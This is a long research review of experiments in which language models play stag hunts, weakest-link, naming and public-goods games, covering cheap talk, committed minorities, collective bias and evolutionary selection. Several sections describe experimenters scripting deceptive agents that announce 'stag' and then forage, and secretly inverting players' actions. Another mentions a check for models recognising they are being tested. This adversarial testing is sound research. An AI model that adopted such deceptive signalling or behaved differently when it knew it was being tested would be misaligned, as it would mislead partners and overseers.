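Experimenters can also describe the player in the prompt, for instance by adding the sentence "You are risk averse". Affonso registered tests with such personality prompts but did not run them at scale. For a model that follows the instruction and calculates from the payoffs, Mohammadi and colleagues' formula predicts that moderate risk aversion (θ = −0.5) would raise the thresholds in Affonso's two stag hunts from 0.67 to 0.88 and from 0.75 to 0.94. A model that assigned a fairly high probability to its partner choosing stag would then have good reason to switch from stag to hare.

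The phrase "risk averse" points to the safe option without any arithmetic, so a switch alone wouldn't show that the model had made this calculation. A better test would keep the sentence and vary the payoffs. With a payoff of 1.9 for hunting alone in the standard game, the threshold is about 0.18 at this level of risk aversion. A cautious player who uses the payoffs should still hunt with most partners, so a model that forages is responding to the phrase.

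The students in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment hardly changed their play when the payment scheme removed the reason for caution. A model that always forages after being given one sentence about risk aversion would therefore respond more to that description than the students did to a real change in their exposure to risk. It would be a poor stand-in for a cautious person, even if its choices looked plausible.

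### Reasoning about a partner, a cooperative habit or a remembered game

A model may often choose stag because it predicts that its partner will probably hunt. It may also do so because fine-tuning has made cooperative answers more likely, or because it recognises a famous game and repeats the textbook lesson that joint hunting is best. All three explanations predict the same high stag rate in a single game.

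If models cooperated only out of general habit, they would do so about equally in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Llama 3.3 70B did, cooperating 84 per cent of the time in both. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B usually hunted stag but seldom cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so they must have responded to some difference between the games. However, the crude rule GPT-4 seemed to follow, aiming for the largest payoff, would be enough to explain this.

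GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are more puzzling, because both cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating never serves a player's own interest, than in the stag hunt, where it can. One possible explanation is that the models were trained to avoid exploiting others and to be careful when the stakes are high. A player who defects in a prisoner's dilemma gains at the other's expense, while one who chooses hare only declines to take a chance on the other player. The stories don't test this explanation directly.

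The models' explanations give limited help in understanding their choices. Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 in a few cases why it had made its choice. In the stag hunt between chief executives, it called the game a classic prisoner's dilemma, noted that D was safer, and then chose C because the other executive would also see that joint cooperation paid most. It misidentified the game but still gave a sensible argument about its partner. Robinson and Burden likewise found that choices varied just as much when a model named the prisoner's dilemma in its answer, so recognising a game, rightly or wrongly, evidently does not determine a model's choice.

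Cobben and colleagues analysed about 12,000 written explanations from four models over all their games. Arguments about total welfare appeared more often when the pair reached the best joint outcome, and arguments about maximising one's own payoff appeared more often when it didn't. This is a correlation, and a model might choose first and produce a matching argument afterwards. They also looked for signs that models recognised they were being tested, and found them in only one of 480 stag hunt explanations. That makes it less likely that the models changed their behaviour because of a test, but a model can recognise a stag hunt without suspecting a test.

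Renaming the actions is the simplest control against recall of training data. Affonso replaced "stag" and "hare" with neutral letters, but Lorè and Heydari used C and D, the standard abbreviations for "cooperate" and "defect". Even with neutral letters, a model trained on enough game theory can recognise a stag hunt from its four payoffs. Researchers studying naming games similarly dispute how much of the models' behaviour comes from descriptions of the experiment in their training data.

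Changing the payoffs or the description of the partner is more informative. The table starts from Affonso's standard stag hunt, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, and shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies.

| Change to the prompt | Reasoning about the partner | Cooperative habit | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar story replaces the standard one, with the same payoffs and the same information about the partner | Same choice | Same choice | Hunting may fall |
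| Hunting alone pays −10, so the threshold rises to 0.92 | Hunting falls | Still hunts | Still hunts |
| Foraging beside a hunter pays 5, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma | Defects | Still cooperates | Still cooperates if the model misses the change |
| The partner hunts 60 per cent of the time, not 90 | Switches to foraging | Still hunts | Still hunts |

The last change is the most direct. If the partner hunts 90 per cent of the time, hunting earns 3.6 on average and foraging earns 2.9. At 60 per cent, hunting earns 2.4 and foraging earns 2.6. A model that hunts in the first case and forages in the second is using both the payoffs and the information about its partner. It could still be bad at guessing how often an unknown partner hunts, which is the harder part of a real stag hunt.

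Experimenters could give models the sixteen games that Dal Bó and colleagues gave their students, labelling the options with neutral letters, shuffling their order and playing one round per prompt. They could then compare the models' choices with the students' first choices, game by game. A model that chose to hunt stag 80 per cent of the time in every game would look more cooperative than the students on average, but its choices would not vary with risk as theirs did.

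## Groups of language models that play repeatedly and talk

When groups of language models play a stag hunt for several rounds, experimenters can let them exchange messages first or limit what they see of one another. The games in recent experiments differ greatly in difficulty. The table applies the group threshold to four of them, using only the highest and lowest effort levels in the weakest-link game. In all four, foraging gives the same payoff whatever the others do.

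| Game | Players | Hunters needed | Successful hunt | Foraging | Failed hunt | Chance of success needed | Chance needed per partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word messages | 4 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Inverted actions | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Observation links | 10 | 10 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Weakest link | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

In the five-player game, a player whose partners all choose by coin toss does better by hunting, which earns an average of 2.75, compared with 2 for foraging. In the other three games, foraging is better for such a player.

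### One word before each hunt

Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* if it has no direct effect on payoffs and doesn't bind the sender. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested cheap talk in the four-player game with Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3. Without messages, groups with one player from each model family had a cooperation rate of zero. When every player first broadcast a single word, the rate rose to 96.7 per cent. In groups of two pairs, with each pair from one family, it rose from 52.2 to 100 per cent. The players soon settled on the word "stag", which made up 73 per cent of messages in cooperative rounds.

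Players have a reason to believe an announcement of "stag", because a player who plans to forage earns 3 whatever the others do and so gains nothing by lying. In Affonso's standard stag hunt, by contrast, a forager earns more when its partner hunts than when its partner also forages, so it might lie to get its partner to hunt.

The word may not account for all of the improvement, because the prompts also differed in other ways. Only players with a message stage read that their goal in that stage was to help the group coordinate, for their own benefit. A control group that received this instruction but no messages would separate the two effects.

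Madmoun and Lahlou also tried a training curriculum in a different game. In each of ten rounds, four players chose how many tokens to keep and how many to put in a shared pot, and they could pay to punish one another. Some groups first played shorter games, including two kinds of prisoner's dilemma. After each shorter game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a brief strategic lesson, which the experimenters added to later prompts. Groups with the full curriculum earned 153.6 tokens per player, 27 per cent less than the 211.7 earned by groups with no preparation.

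The written lessons seem to have lowered earnings. Groups that played the same sequence with bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully, earned 251.1. In the full curriculum, 62 per cent of the reasoning that Madmoun and Lahlou classified carried over the expectation that others would defect, compared with under 5 per cent after bland advice. A lesson from a prisoner's dilemma could plausibly make a player too pessimistic in a stag hunt as well, but they didn't test this. The results also can't be used to compare messages with training, because the two headline figures come from different games. Their check on newer models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, also used the token game.

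### A member who says "stag" and forages

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) used the same four-player game to test the effect of false messages. In computer science, a "Byzantine" participant in a network is one that may behave arbitrarily or maliciously. Here, the Byzantine player was scripted to always broadcast "stag" and then forage. Each condition had 20 trials of five rounds, and the players saw all earlier words, actions and payoffs.

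When the same four models played without a scripted player, all four hunted together in 77 per cent of rounds. The next table shows how often the unscripted players hunted.

| Scripted players | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One, always forages | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two, always forage | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
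| One, forages half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

If one member always forages, every hunt fails, so the others do better by foraging too. Many players kept hunting anyway. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched permanently to foraging in every trial, while Qwen did so in 2 of 15 and Llama in 3 of 13. The models that switched averaged 2.42 points per round, and those that kept hunting averaged 0.45.

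Hunting when the hunt is bound to fail helps nobody. The foragers get 3 either way and the other hunters get 0, so even an agent with a high prosociality α has no reason to do it. El Mir and colleagues suggest that cooperative models suffer an "alignment tax" when they meet hostile partners, but in one example Qwen's reasoning looks more like a misreading of the evidence than generosity. Qwen acknowledged that a player had foraged in every earlier round, then took the repeated friendly words as a sign of growing trust.

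The division into two types is also less stable than El Mir and colleagues report. GPT-4o switched permanently in all 27 of its four-player trials, and in 12 of them it foraged from the start, before anyone had deceived it. In groups of five and six, it switched in only 10 of 27 trials.

The member who foraged half the time posed a harder problem. If the other three always hunted, hunts would succeed half the time and earn each of them an average of 5 points per round, compared with 3 from foraging. Hunting is the better choice for any one of them if each of the other two hunts with probability above √0.6, or about 0.77. Their hunting rate fell from 97 per cent at the start, when hunting was still the better choice, to 62 per cent by the second round, when foraging was better. Many kept hunting anyway, and over the whole game the three averaged 2.37 points per round, less than they would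 have earned by always foraging.

### Who hears whom

El Mir and colleagues then removed the scripted player and limited which messages each player could read. In a ring, each player read its two neighbours' messages. In a star, the central player read every message, and the others read only the central player's. Only some groups learned of these limits from the prompt. The table shows how often all four players hunted.

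| Messages | Told who could read what | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that hunts fail because players reason about what they can't see, not because they lack information. The ring supports only the second half of this claim. Players who unknowingly read only two of the three other words hunted together every time, so the missing word alone did not make hunts fail.

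The other half is less certain because the prompts differed in more than whether they disclosed the limits. The prompts that disclosed them also asked players to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. The prompts that kept the limits secret left out the number of players, so a player in the secret ring could take the group to have three members, which lowers the required chance per partner from 0.67 to 0.55.

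The first row of the table shows that wording mattered even when everyone read every message, since results under the two versions of the prompt differed by 30 percentage points. A fairer test would use two prompts that differ only by one sentence about hidden messages.

In a star with one scripted forager, the other players hunted 13 per cent of the time if the forager was at the centre and 28 per cent if it was not. Players who knew they were in a star hunted only 24 per cent of the time with no scripted forager, so a forager away from the centre added no visible harm. El Mir and colleagues, however, say that false messages and restricted communication multiply each other's harm.

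### When a program reverses the choice

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) corrupted some players' actions as well as their reports in the five-player game. All five players were copies of the same model, one of seven that included GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They spoke in a fixed order for up to four rounds, each giving a choice, a confidence score and a one-sentence reason that later players could read.

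Before the game, a program picked one to four players to corrupt. When a corrupted player chose stag, the program recorded stag for analysis but showed hare to the others and used hare to decide whether the hunt succeeded. It also had the same model write a reason for choosing hare. It switched hare to stag in the same way. No player was told which players were corrupted, or how many.

Liu and colleagues measured success twice, from the original choices and from the executed ones. As the corrupted share rose from 20 to 80 per cent, success fell from 97 to 78 per cent by original choices and from 97 to 12 per cent by executed choices.

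Most of that second drop follows from arithmetic. Suppose all five players choose stag in every round and ignore everything they read:

| Corrupted players | Hunters left after inversion | Success with inverted choices | Success if corrupted players' actions are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 88% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 69% |

A hunt needs three hunters, so it must fail once inversion reverses the choices of three players who chose to hunt. The sharp fall can therefore occur without any loss of trust. With four corrupted players, a hunt can succeed only if at least two of them originally chose hare and the program switched them to hunting. The remaining 12 per cent of successes therefore depended on players who had chosen hare.

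The last column helps explain a further test on three of the models, across several group sizes. When the program replaced corrupted players' choices with random ones, executed success in the first round was 82 per cent, compared with 61 per cent when it reversed them. By the third round, the two rates were equal. The early gap is in the direction expected from arithmetic alone.

Players responded to the reports they read. In Liu and colleagues' regression, a player who had seen only stag reports was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag than one who had seen only hare reports. Liu and colleagues also compared players' choices with a rule that treats the share of stag reports as the probability that each other player will choose stag, and selects stag if this exceeds the game's threshold. The rule matched 83 per cent of choices overall but only 62 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.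 This agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how well a simpler rule, such as always choosing stag, would have done.

Slow adjustment reduced what honest players earned. They averaged 1.70 per round with three corrupted players and 1.44 with four, although foraging would have guaranteed them 2. The prompt may have contributed to the slow adjustment, since it told players to help the group reach the best equilibrium, whereas El Mir and colleagues' players had to maximise their own score.

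Liu and colleagues describe foraging by everyone as the risk-dominant outcome, but with a threshold of 0.39 per partner, hunting is the better reply to random play. High rates of original stag choices are therefore less surprising here than in the four-player game. The experiment also lacks five-player groups with no corruption. Because the program changed reports and actions together, the results can't isolate the effect of misleading talk. Isolating it would require falsifying the reports while still carrying out the original choices.

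### Ten players who see past choices

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, allowed no messages. Ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5 7B played for 20 rounds. After each round they learned whether the hunt had succeeded and how many players had foraged, but not which ones. The experimenters also added between 0 and 90 links. Each link let one player see another's past choices, so with 90 links every player could see the past choices of all the others.

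The threshold of 0.94 makes this the most demanding of the four games. A single forager reduces the group's total for the round from 200 points to 12, while ten foragers would earn 120. Ilami and Heydari required all ten players to hunt because the model coordinated too easily under any weaker requirement. They use the stag hunt as a control in which extra information should make little difference.

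Their score gives less weight to later rounds. A group that always hunts scores about 2,570, and one that always forages scores about 1,540. Groups with no links averaged 2,082 and fully linked groups 2,408. However, the number of links had almost no correlation with the score, and when individual runs were compared, those without links more often did slightly better. A few failed groups probably lowered the average for groups without links.

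Arranging 40 links in different ways also made no statistically clear difference. Groups averaged 2,536, close to the maximum, in a network of two tightly knit halves joined by a bridge. Groups in that same network did worst in the games where selfish choices hurt the group, such as those about paying into a common pot.

These groups do not always succeed. When Ilami and Heydari used a smaller budget of links and held most of it back until late in the game, the average score was 1,247, less than players would have earned by foraging throughout. With 12 runs per setting, even this shortfall was not statistically clear, but it shows how much the average can fall when a few players forage.

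The links did influence individual choices. Players shifted towards the earlier choices of the players they could see, and this effect was stronger in the stag hunt than in any of the other five games. Choices by players they couldn't see had almost no effect. Imitation keeps a group hunting, but it would spread foraging just as well. The prompt favoured hunting from the start, because it told players that everyone earns far more when the group coordinates on stag.

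### Weakest-link play and deliberation

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters play the weakest-link game. Ten copies of one model, split into two groups of five, each chose an effort from 0 to 10. A player earned twice the lowest effort among all ten, minus its own effort. Most simulations lasted five rounds, and each model played 50 in the basic setting.

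Play was close to the best outcome 64 per cent of the time, by far the highest figure among the six games in the study. The students in Van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, whose payoffs had the same two-to-one ratio, mostly fell to the lowest effort within ten rounds. Group size explains little of the difference, because the chance that each partner chooses high effort must be about 0.93 in a group of ten, and 0.95 in a group of fifteen, for high effort to be worthwhile.

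The models had two advantages over the students. Each played with copies of itself, which are likely to reason in the same way. They also read in the prompt that everyone would do best if all players chose 10, though this required trust. That gave each model a reason to expect 10 from the others. The students had to find the best effort level in a payoff table and guess whether others would aim for it.

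The experiment's software also has a deliberation stage, in which each player writes one to three sentences to its own group before choosing. This talk can solve only part of the coordination problem, because the lowest effort across both groups counts. Even a player certain that its four groupmates will choose high effort would benefit from choosing it only if each of the five players in the other group does so with probability above 0.87.

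Kumar and colleagues' main statistical model of play has no term for deliberation, so the 64 per cent figure can't be attributed to talk. It does estimate the effects of two other prompts, averaged over all six games. Asking the language models to reason step by step made no clear difference. Asking them to think about the other players' minds moved play slightly towards the best outcome, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

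When the same models analysed scientific data in teams, those that had chosen higher efforts in the game wrote more accurate but less complete reports.

### Corrupted reports and rare mistakes

An inverted action resembles a mistake in the evolutionary models in one way, since the other players see it and respond to it. Counting the mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium gives different predictions for these games. In the four-player game, one player foraging by mistake makes foraging the better reply for the rest, but three must hunt by mistake before the fourth gains by joining them. With ten players, the counts are one and nine, so rare mistakes would favour foraging in the long run in both games. In the five-player game, it takes three mistakes to leave hunting and two to leave foraging, so rare mistakes would favour hunting.

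But the corruption in these experiments affects the same players in every round, and they make up between a fifth and four fifths of Liu and colleagues' five-player groups. A player in the 1993 models who errs can return to the better reply in a later period, but a scripted forager never does. With one such player in a group of four, the other three no longer have a hunting equilibrium. The collapse of hunting there can't show which of two equilibria the models select, because only one remains. The member who foraged half the time is closer to a player who makes mistakes, but an error rate of one half in a single player is still far from the small, equal rates that the theory assumes.

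The experiments are also much too short to test a long-run prediction. If each of four players errs independently 1 per cent of the time, somebody in a hunting group forages by mistake about once in 25 rounds. At least three players in a foraging group hunt by mistake in the same round only about once in 250,000 rounds. El Mir and colleagues' five-round trials therefore mostly test which outcome a group reaches first. In groups without a scripted player, hunting fell from 98 to 85 per cent, and it could have kept falling towards foraging or soon levelled off.

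Language models may not make the kind of mistakes the theory describes, either. Copies of one model that read similar prompts could make mistakes together, so three simultaneous mistakes would be much more common than the calculation implies. Their mistakes may also not become rarer with practice. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, found that groups of language models kept switching their choices, overreacted to feedback and learned little from one game to the next, while human groups clearly improved.

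A direct test would start some groups from hunting and others from foraging, then reverse a small, new random sample of all players' choices in each round. If the program reversed 10 per cent of choices in the four-player game, at least three players in a foraging group would hunt in the same round about once in 270 rounds. A few thousand rounds would then give groups a realistic chance to move from foraging to hunting or from hunting to foraging.

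## Conventions and selection in populations of language models

In the group stag hunts, one outcome paid everyone more than the other. The *naming game* removes that difference. Players have to agree on a name for something, and any name works equally well as long as everyone uses it. At each step, two randomly chosen players each pick a name from a list. They both gain if the names match and lose otherwise. Each player remembers only its last few games and never sees what the rest of the population does.

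Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play this game. Each player gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt described a game between two players and listed up to five of the agent's past games, with both players' choices and the payoff. It didn't mention a population or a change of partner, so the agents had no reason to aim for agreement beyond the next game.

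With two names, this is a coordination game with h = m = 100 and c = g = −50. The threshold is 150/300, or one half. The two names have the same payoff and are equally safe, so neither payoff dominance, risk dominance nor stochastic stability selects one over the other. If one name wins far more often than the other, the difference can't come from the payoffs.

### How a favourite emerges

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran populations of 24 agents. The agents in each population were all copies of the same model, either Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 (all with 70 billion parameters) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ten names to choose from, every population settled on a single name, within about 15 rounds for all models except Llama 2. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement at about the same speed.

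Early on, Llama 3.1 agents choosing between two names, Q and M, repeated their name 99 per cent of the time after a match and switched 97 per cent of the time after a mismatch. These two habits can't produce agreement on their own. If a Q-player meets an M-player and both switch, they swap names, and the number of agents using each name stays the same. Agreement must come from how agents respond to longer records of play.

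The preference for M also emerges with those longer records. Agents with no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which was not distinguishable from chance in 10,000 samples. After two mismatches, agents that had played M and then Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. The two figures would be equal if agents treated the names alike. By the third game, agents chose M 56 per cent of the time overall, and as M spread, agents succeeded with it more often.

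Flint Ashery and colleagues call the result *collective bias*, because the population favours a name that its members do not favour at the start. The table shows the results for Q and M. The last two columns give the share of agents that must keep using the other name to overturn an established convention.

| Model | First choices of M | Runs won by M | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
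| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 12.5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 67% | 46% |

The evidence of bias in Claude is weak. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time, and both of Claude's conventions were equally hard to overturn. The bias is clear for the Llama models, though calling their individual agents unbiased is a slight overstatement, because this is true only when they have no memory. A single Llama 3.1 agent would favour M if shown the right records. Fine-tuning doesn't seem to be the cause, since a version of Llama 3.1 without it also came to favour one of two random strings.

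### Committed minorities

To measure how firmly a convention holds, Flint Ashery and colleagues started with a population whose memories contained only one name. They then added *committed* agents, who used the other name in every game. If there were enough committed agents, the rest of the population switched to their name.

A simple rule gives a yardstick for these numbers. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever of the two names most of its last five partners used, which is the better reply to a sample of five in Young's model. If a share c of the population is committed and a share x currently uses the new name, the next share is

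c + (1 − c) × P(x)

where P(x) is the chance that at least three of five partners used the new name. In a large population, the new name takes over completely once c exceeds about 16.5 per cent. Below that, it stalls at a low level.

Claude's 21 per cent is close to this figure, especially since change is slow near the tipping point and most of the tests allowed only 30 rounds. The Llama models are much further from it, in both directions. In Llama 3 populations, one committed agent in 48 could overturn Q. Llama 2 agents kept using M until committed agents made up two thirds of the population.

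Populations of Llama 3.1 agents that all started with Q abandoned it even when there were no committed agents and every game was earning them 100 points. Agents tried the other name more often under the weak convention than under the strong one. Bergin and Lipman studied unequal mistake rates of this kind.

According to *Indirect tipping* (2026), the size of the minority needed to overturn a convention depends on which alternative the minority promotes, and briefly promoting an intermediate convention can help a small minority succeed. In the three-convention example of Young's method, moving from A to C was likewise easier through B than directly.

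### Why larger populations are more predictable

Running a language model for every choice is too slow for large populations. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) instead recorded each model's probability of choosing each of two words for every possible memory. With five remembered games, there are 1,365 possible memories. Looking up these probabilities made it possible to simulate thousands of agents. The paper tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (a Qwen model) this way, with eleven pairs of socially loaded words.

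Interaction sometimes strengthened individual preferences, sometimes reversed them and sometimes created new ones. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". When choosing between "her" and "his", the four models had almost the same individual tendencies, but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his".

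The favoured convention won more often as the population grew. GPT-4o agents started with no preference between "White" and "African", but "African" won 63, 72, 98 and 100 per cent of runs at four increasing population sizes. The population size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Flint and colleagues explain this with an equation for a population so large that luck averages out. Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k. Then

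dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i × x_j × P_k(i, j)

where P_k(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents who leave memory k and the sum counts those who arrive at it. Every run starts with empty memories, so a very large population always follows the same path into the same basin of attraction. In a small population, a few lucky early matches can carry play into the other basin.

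For some pairs of words, agreement on the weaker word was unstable, so any disturbance would end it. For others, agreement on either word was stable, and the favourite won only because the population started in its basin of attraction. A large population that began with the weaker word would therefore keep it, whereas under stochastic stability the starting point would not matter. A few large Llama populations never agreed on a word. With "less" and "more", for example, agreement on either word was unstable.

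### A comparison with human groups

In one experiment with human groups playing the naming game, a committed minority changed the group's convention once it reached between 21 and 25 per cent of the group. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compares twelve open-weight models with this and other human results. Each population had 24 agents, which chose from ten names and had a memory of five games. Ten of the twelve models formed conventions.

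Six of them did so after exactly 50 games, the earliest possible point, since the test looked for agreement over the last 50. Bin Tareaf had kept the full record for five of the six, and in those the agents matched on the first name in the list in every one of the first 20 games. Random choice would produce a match one time in ten. The agents did not need to negotiate, because they all saw the same list and picked its first entry.

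Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list. The five models still agreed on the same name as before, but needed 75 to 129 games. Gemma 2 needed 250 games, up from 130. Qwen2.5 7B took 14 to 24 times as long as before and failed to agree in one run out of three. So the models shared a preference for particular names as well as for the top of the list. Even with shuffled lists, the models were much faster than the simple agents of the original naming game, which typically need about 2,000 games. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the lists from the start, so list order doesn't explain their results.

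In one run with Qwen3 32B, six committed agents among 24 overturned an established convention after 162 games, or between 13 and 14 games per agent. That 25 per cent share matches the upper end of the human range, but Bin Tareaf presents the run only as an illustration. Across models, two tipped at 20 per cent, five tipped at 30 or 40 per cent, and two kept their convention at every minority size tested. None fell within the human range, but the test used only a few sizes, so a model listed at 30 per cent may have a true tipping point not far above 25. A single figure per model is also questionable because the Llama results show that it can depend heavily on which name the minority is trying to replace.

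Conventions were also sensitive to formatting. Presenting the description of an agent's character as a table instead of a sentence reduced Phi-3's rate of agreement from 90 per cent to zero. Bin Tareaf also reports that rewarding mismatches didn't reverse the formation of conventions, and counts this as a sign of robustness. But if agents kept agreeing on a name when agreement lost them points, they were ignoring the payoffs.

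### Did the models already know the result?

Many published papers describe the naming game, and they are probably in language models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may just be reproducing that literature. They showed 14 models the game's rules and asked what the setup resembled, what to do after a success and how play would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted how play would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation narrows an agent's options to the matched name after each success, which would make further matches on it trivial.

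Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, argue that the narrowing rule is a standard part of the game, and that the hard part is getting pairs who have settled on different names to agree. To address the main objection, they asked the models how many opponents they faced. The models always answered one, whereas the literature on naming games is about populations. A player who thinks it has a single partner should stick to the first name that works. If every player did this, the population would remain split.

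They also point out that an agent that knows the game still can't tell which of several equal names will win. A model that was just repeating a strategy from its training data should keep an established convention, since that is the textbook advice. Yet committed minorities overturned conventions, and Llama 3.1 populations abandoned one on their own.

The reply is convincing about which name wins and when it loses, because no textbook describes Llama 3.1's preference for M. It is less convincing about why agents try to match at all. A model could easily have learned from its training data to repeat a success and switch after a failure, and recognizing the game might make it follow that rule more closely. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept this possibility but consider it harmless, since the prompt rewards matching anyway. In Bin Tareaf's tests, whether a model could name an experiment did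 not predict how it behaved in it.

### The missing experiment

No published naming-game experiment with language models appears to give one convention a higher payoff than another. Flint Ashery and colleagues left unequal payoffs to future work. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) places 16 agents on networks with three neighbours each, and *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the recorded probabilities of Flint and colleagues on networks, but both keep the plain matching game. The conventions in *Indirect tipping* also have equal payoffs, although the paper notes in its discussion that many real alternatives differ in welfare.

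Raising the reward for one name would not be enough to fill this gap. If a match on M earned 150 points and a match on Q earned 100, while a mismatch still lost 50, M would be payoff-dominant and, with a threshold of 0.43, also risk-dominant, so its success wouldn't show which property mattered. The running example's payoffs would separate the two properties, with one name standing for hunting and the other for foraging. Experimenters would also have to swap the names' roles in half the runs, because a preference like Llama 3.1's for M could otherwise decide the result.

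### Copying the model that earned more

Agents in the naming game change their choices but remain copies of the same model. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) instead treats each of five models as a strategy that can spread through a population. The models are Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3 235B.

The game has six players with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. Players keep what they don't contribute, but if the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe wipes out all savings with probability r. At r = 0.9, six players who each contribute 20 keep 20, while six who contribute nothing keep 4 on average. Both outcomes are equilibria. If players choose only between these two totals, the game is a stag hunt in which all six must cooperate. Contributing 20 is then worthwhile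 when the chance that all five others do so exceeds 1/9, or about 0.64 for each partner if they choose independently.

The models mostly followed fixed patterns. Gemini contributed 2 in almost every round at every level of risk r, even at r = 0, where contributing could only reduce its payoff. Grok contributed more than necessary. Qwen usually contributed 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so all-Qwen groups reached the target in only 2 per cent of games. All-Gemini groups always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in 11 of 30 games.

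Huynh and colleagues measured what each model earned in groups that mixed two models in every proportion. They then calculated what would happen if agents in a population copied one another's model. An agent compares itself with a random other agent and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−difference in average payoff))

New models enter so rarely that each either takes over or dies out before the next arrives. The calculation gives the long-run share of time that each model would make up the whole population.

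In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same group, Qwen was favoured at every level of risk examined. Group members succeed or fail together, so whoever contributes less ends up ahead of the others, even if the shortfall makes the group miss its target. At r = 0.9, a model drawn according to the models' long-run shares of this population reached the target in 47 per cent of games with its own copies, compared with 76 per cent for a model chosen at random.

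In a population of 30 that mixed at random across tables, Gemini was favoured at r = 0.5 and 0.9. A Qwen player still beat the Gemini players at its own table, but Gemini players elsewhere kept their 20 units and raised Gemini's average. The switch to Gemini came at a population of only seven or eight. At r = 0.1, Qwen was favoured in both populations. Population size also affected the outcome in Miękisz's stag hunts, where players copied the action with the higher payoff.

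The analysis applies a mathematical model of evolutionary selection with rare mutations to payoffs from real games between deployed models. But the copying happened only in the calculation. No agent in the experiment saw that another had earned more and adopted its model, and no strategy beyond the original five could arise. The winners stayed the same in several checks, including stronger selection and larger populations, but could change if selection was weak or if one of the five models was left out.

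The calculation also assumes that a model's behaviour is fixed, but it can change with the prompt. When Huynh and colleagues told agents that only their own final cash mattered, GPT-5.6 Luna's average contribution at r = 0.1 fell from about 20 units to 7.7, though it still contributed its full share at r = 0.9. People who replace low-earning agents would therefore be selecting a model together with its prompt, and a different prompt could change which model is selected.

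## Language models in a team task with a costly check

A developer can rewrite a model's prompt or train its parameters instead of choosing among fixed models. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried both in a game where each agent can protect its teammate at its own expense. Economists use *moral hazard* to mean a problem that arises when effort is costly and hard for others to observe. Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that team members who share what they produce tend to put in too little such effort.

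### How a check works

Two agents run on the same model, and each is responsible for a case with four options. Every option has a visible value, but one is secretly unsafe. Each agent should choose its most valuable safe option, but only its teammate can find out which option is unsafe. A game has three stages:

1. Each agent either answers an easy question about its own case, which earns 0.35, or pays a cost to learn the unsafe option in its teammate's case.
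2. An agent that checked can post a warning.
3. Each agent reads the warnings and chooses an option for its own case. A correct choice earns it 0.15, and each agent gets another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

For example, an agent might have options worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, with the first one unsafe. It would choose 13 and fail without a warning, but choose 8 if warned.

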